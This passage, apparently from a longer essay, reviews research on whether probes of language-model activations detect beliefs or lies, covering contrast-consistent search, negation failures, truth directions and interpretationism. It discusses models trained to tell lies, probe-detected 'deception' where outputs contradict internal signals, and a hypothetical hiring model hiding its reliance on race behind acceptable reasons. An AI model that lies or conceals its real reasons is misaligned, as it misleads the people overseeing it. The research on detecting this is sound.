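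Across ten datasets and five older models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' adjusted outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model didn't fall. One would expect this if the model had a stable estimate and the prompt had changed only its outputs.

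However, the loss isn't defined in terms of truth, so a probe can minimise it by tracking any property that exactly one statement in each pair has. If the questions are about a leaflet that contains errors, the probe could track either agreement with the leaflet or agreement with the facts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the method's assumption that, once the difference between "yes" and "no" has been removed, the most prominent remaining difference should be the model's knowledge. That difference may be something else.

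### When probes and outputs disagree

When a probe gives the right answer and the output gives the wrong one, it does not necessarily mean that the model knows the truth and hides it. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined what such disagreements consist of. They used labelled data to train probes on two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and compared the probes' answers with the models' own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

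| Questions | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Science exam questions | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| True and false claims | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues distinguished three ways in which a probe can do better:

- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, but the probe is unsure. The activations then contain doubt about the answer, without a clear correct one.
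- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confident and right while the output is confident and wrong.

Only the last kind of disagreement would resemble a hidden belief. It was common only for the true and false claims, where the probes also made many confident mistakes. Most other disagreements occurred when the probe or the output was uncertain. On the general and science questions, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Combining the probe and the output gave better results than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons, so neither contained all the relevant information.

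The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three sets of questions. On the true and false claims, the models did little better than guessing, perhaps because they misunderstood the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the pattern for these claims substantially.

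A simpler alternative is to ask the model whether its statement was truthful. In 2025, Anthropic reported that this detected lies, including ones its researchers had trained the models to tell, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82. Its best method, which used a model trained to be honest, reached 0.88. A probe is worth the extra work of reading the model's activations only if it does better than direct questioning. But the models in these tests had not learned to defend their lies, and a model that had might give less useful answers.

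### Negated sentences

A more basic objection is that a probe may not be detecting truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used a Meta model with 33 billion parameters to rebuild a probe that Azaria and Mitchell designed earlier that year. They trained it on labelled true and false statements about several subjects and tested it on another. Probes trained on subjects such as animals and cities correctly classified around 82% of statements about scientific facts, which suggested that the probes had learned something that applied across subjects.

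They then negated the test sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the accuracy of probes on three of the model's layers, which are the successive stages of its computation.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 4th from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
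| 8th from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored around 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would have misjudged nearly every sentence whose original version it had judged correctly. The probes scored between these two figures. They may have responded largely to something that negation doesn't change, such as how often the earth and the sun's orbit appear together in ordinary text.

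For the last column, the training data also included the original, positive version of every test sentence and 550 negated sentences about companies. That raised accuracy to between 53% and 60%, which is still poor. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training sentences would probably help further, but a probe could then learn another property that matches truth only in the new examples. They report that contrast-consistent search also fails to generalise in basic ways, even though it is trained on statements paired with their negations.

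### Truth directions in later work

Many probes score activations by how far they lie along one line in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction. If a model had a general way of marking statements as true, the same direction should separate true statements from false ones on new subjects, in new sentence forms and later in a conversation.

Later studies address each of these requirements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether truth directions carry over to logically transformed statements and to question answering. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes. An extra class is useful because a model may have learned nothing about a statement. Contrast-consistent search would push the probe to choose between "The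 clinic has a dentist" and its negation even if the clinic were invented for the test.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) concerns failures caused by role-play and accidental correlations. Role-play is difficult because when a model is asked to speak as a flat-earther, its activations may reflect what the character would accept. A probe trained on ordinary statements could then wrongly classify the character's view as the model's belief, or the role-play as a lie.

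*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) raises another difficulty for probes. Suppose a probe scores "The clinic has 40 beds" at 0.9 in the first turn and 0.3 in the twentieth. The model may have changed its estimate, or it may represent the same estimate along a different direction. Researchers could tell these apart by testing the probe in the twentieth turn on facts that the conversation had given the model no reason to doubt. If those scores had also fallen, the problem would probably be with the probe. Without such a check, a probe cannot show whether the changes of position that Geng and colleagues measured were changes of belief.

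### Four conditions for an internal belief

These failures led the same two philosophers to ask what a probe should detect. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it asks of the state | Evidence from probes |
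|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is usually right where one would expect the model to know the answer | Labelled probes were right 63% to 89% of the time on GPT2-XL and GPT-J |
| Coherence | Its values for logically related statements fit together | Probes that did well on facts failed on their negations |
| Uniformity | It marks truth in the same way across subjects | Probes transferred between subjects but not to negated sentences |
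| Use | The model relies on it in deciding what to output | A successful probe doesn't establish this |

The last condition is the hardest to test because a model's activations may contain information that has no effect on its answers. Researchers have to change the activations and observe whether the output changes too. Hase and colleagues did something similar when they edited one answer and checked the answers that depended on it.

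The MASK study offers some indirect evidence that internal activations affect what models say. Ren and colleagues trained two Llama 2 models to bring their activations closer to those produced when a model is told to be honest. The models' honesty scores rose by 6.6 and 13.1 percentage points. This evidence concerns a general tendency to be honest, not a belief about any particular fact. Telling the models to be honest raised the scores by similar amounts, 12.2 and 8.8 points.

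Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They say this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in some areas as a result. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein say experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and they accept that the answer may be no.

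Some researchers prefer to look inside a model because the usual methods for measuring human beliefs work badly on models. An economist can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, but a model can't receive money, and money may not motivate it. However, researchers can inspect and alter every number in a model, and they have no comparable access to a human brain.

### Whether predicting behaviour is enough

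Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the case for relying on internal activations. The most capable models' responses to bets matched their other answers well, even though the bets paid nothing.

Those results also support interpretationism, a different account of belief that Smolin and Wilder take from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman. On this account, a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its actions well enough. No particular internal state is required. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) take a related, behaviourist approach in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They tested whether models that accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also accepted "Blackbirds have wings". The models often did, but Ward and colleagues warn that multiple-choice questions give only a narrow view of belief and that the consistency may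 not extend to other situations.

An interpretationist would treat a probe's failure on negated sentences as a fault in the probe and as little evidence about the model. On this view, evidence against belief is behaviour that no sensible set of beliefs would predict. Potash's persistent residuals are evidence of this kind, though the gaps in the best models are small. So are the guessing games, in which copies of the same conversation gave incompatible answers about the secret object. The interpretationist can accept both results by holding that the model has beliefs about a patient described in the prompt but had none about an object it never wrote down.

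The account sets no threshold for how good the predictions must be, which leaves unclear whether a concordance of 0.8, with one pair in five in the wrong order, is enough. It also has to specify which system holds the belief. In BeliefBank, that was the model and its memory together. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

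Herrmann and Levinstein's case for looking inside a model rests largely on what researchers can observe and on the need to check whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones. For example, a model used in hiring might recommend candidates very predictably and give acceptable reasons while relying on the candidates' race. An account based only on its decisions could describe the pattern well but might not reveal which information the model had used. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that belief in general requires an internal representation.

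To combine the two approaches, researchers could look for an internal state that matches *z*, the number inferred from a model's 16 answers about a patient, and then alter that state. If all 16 answers shifted as the equation predicts, while answers about other patients stayed the same, the result would be evidence of a belief on either account.
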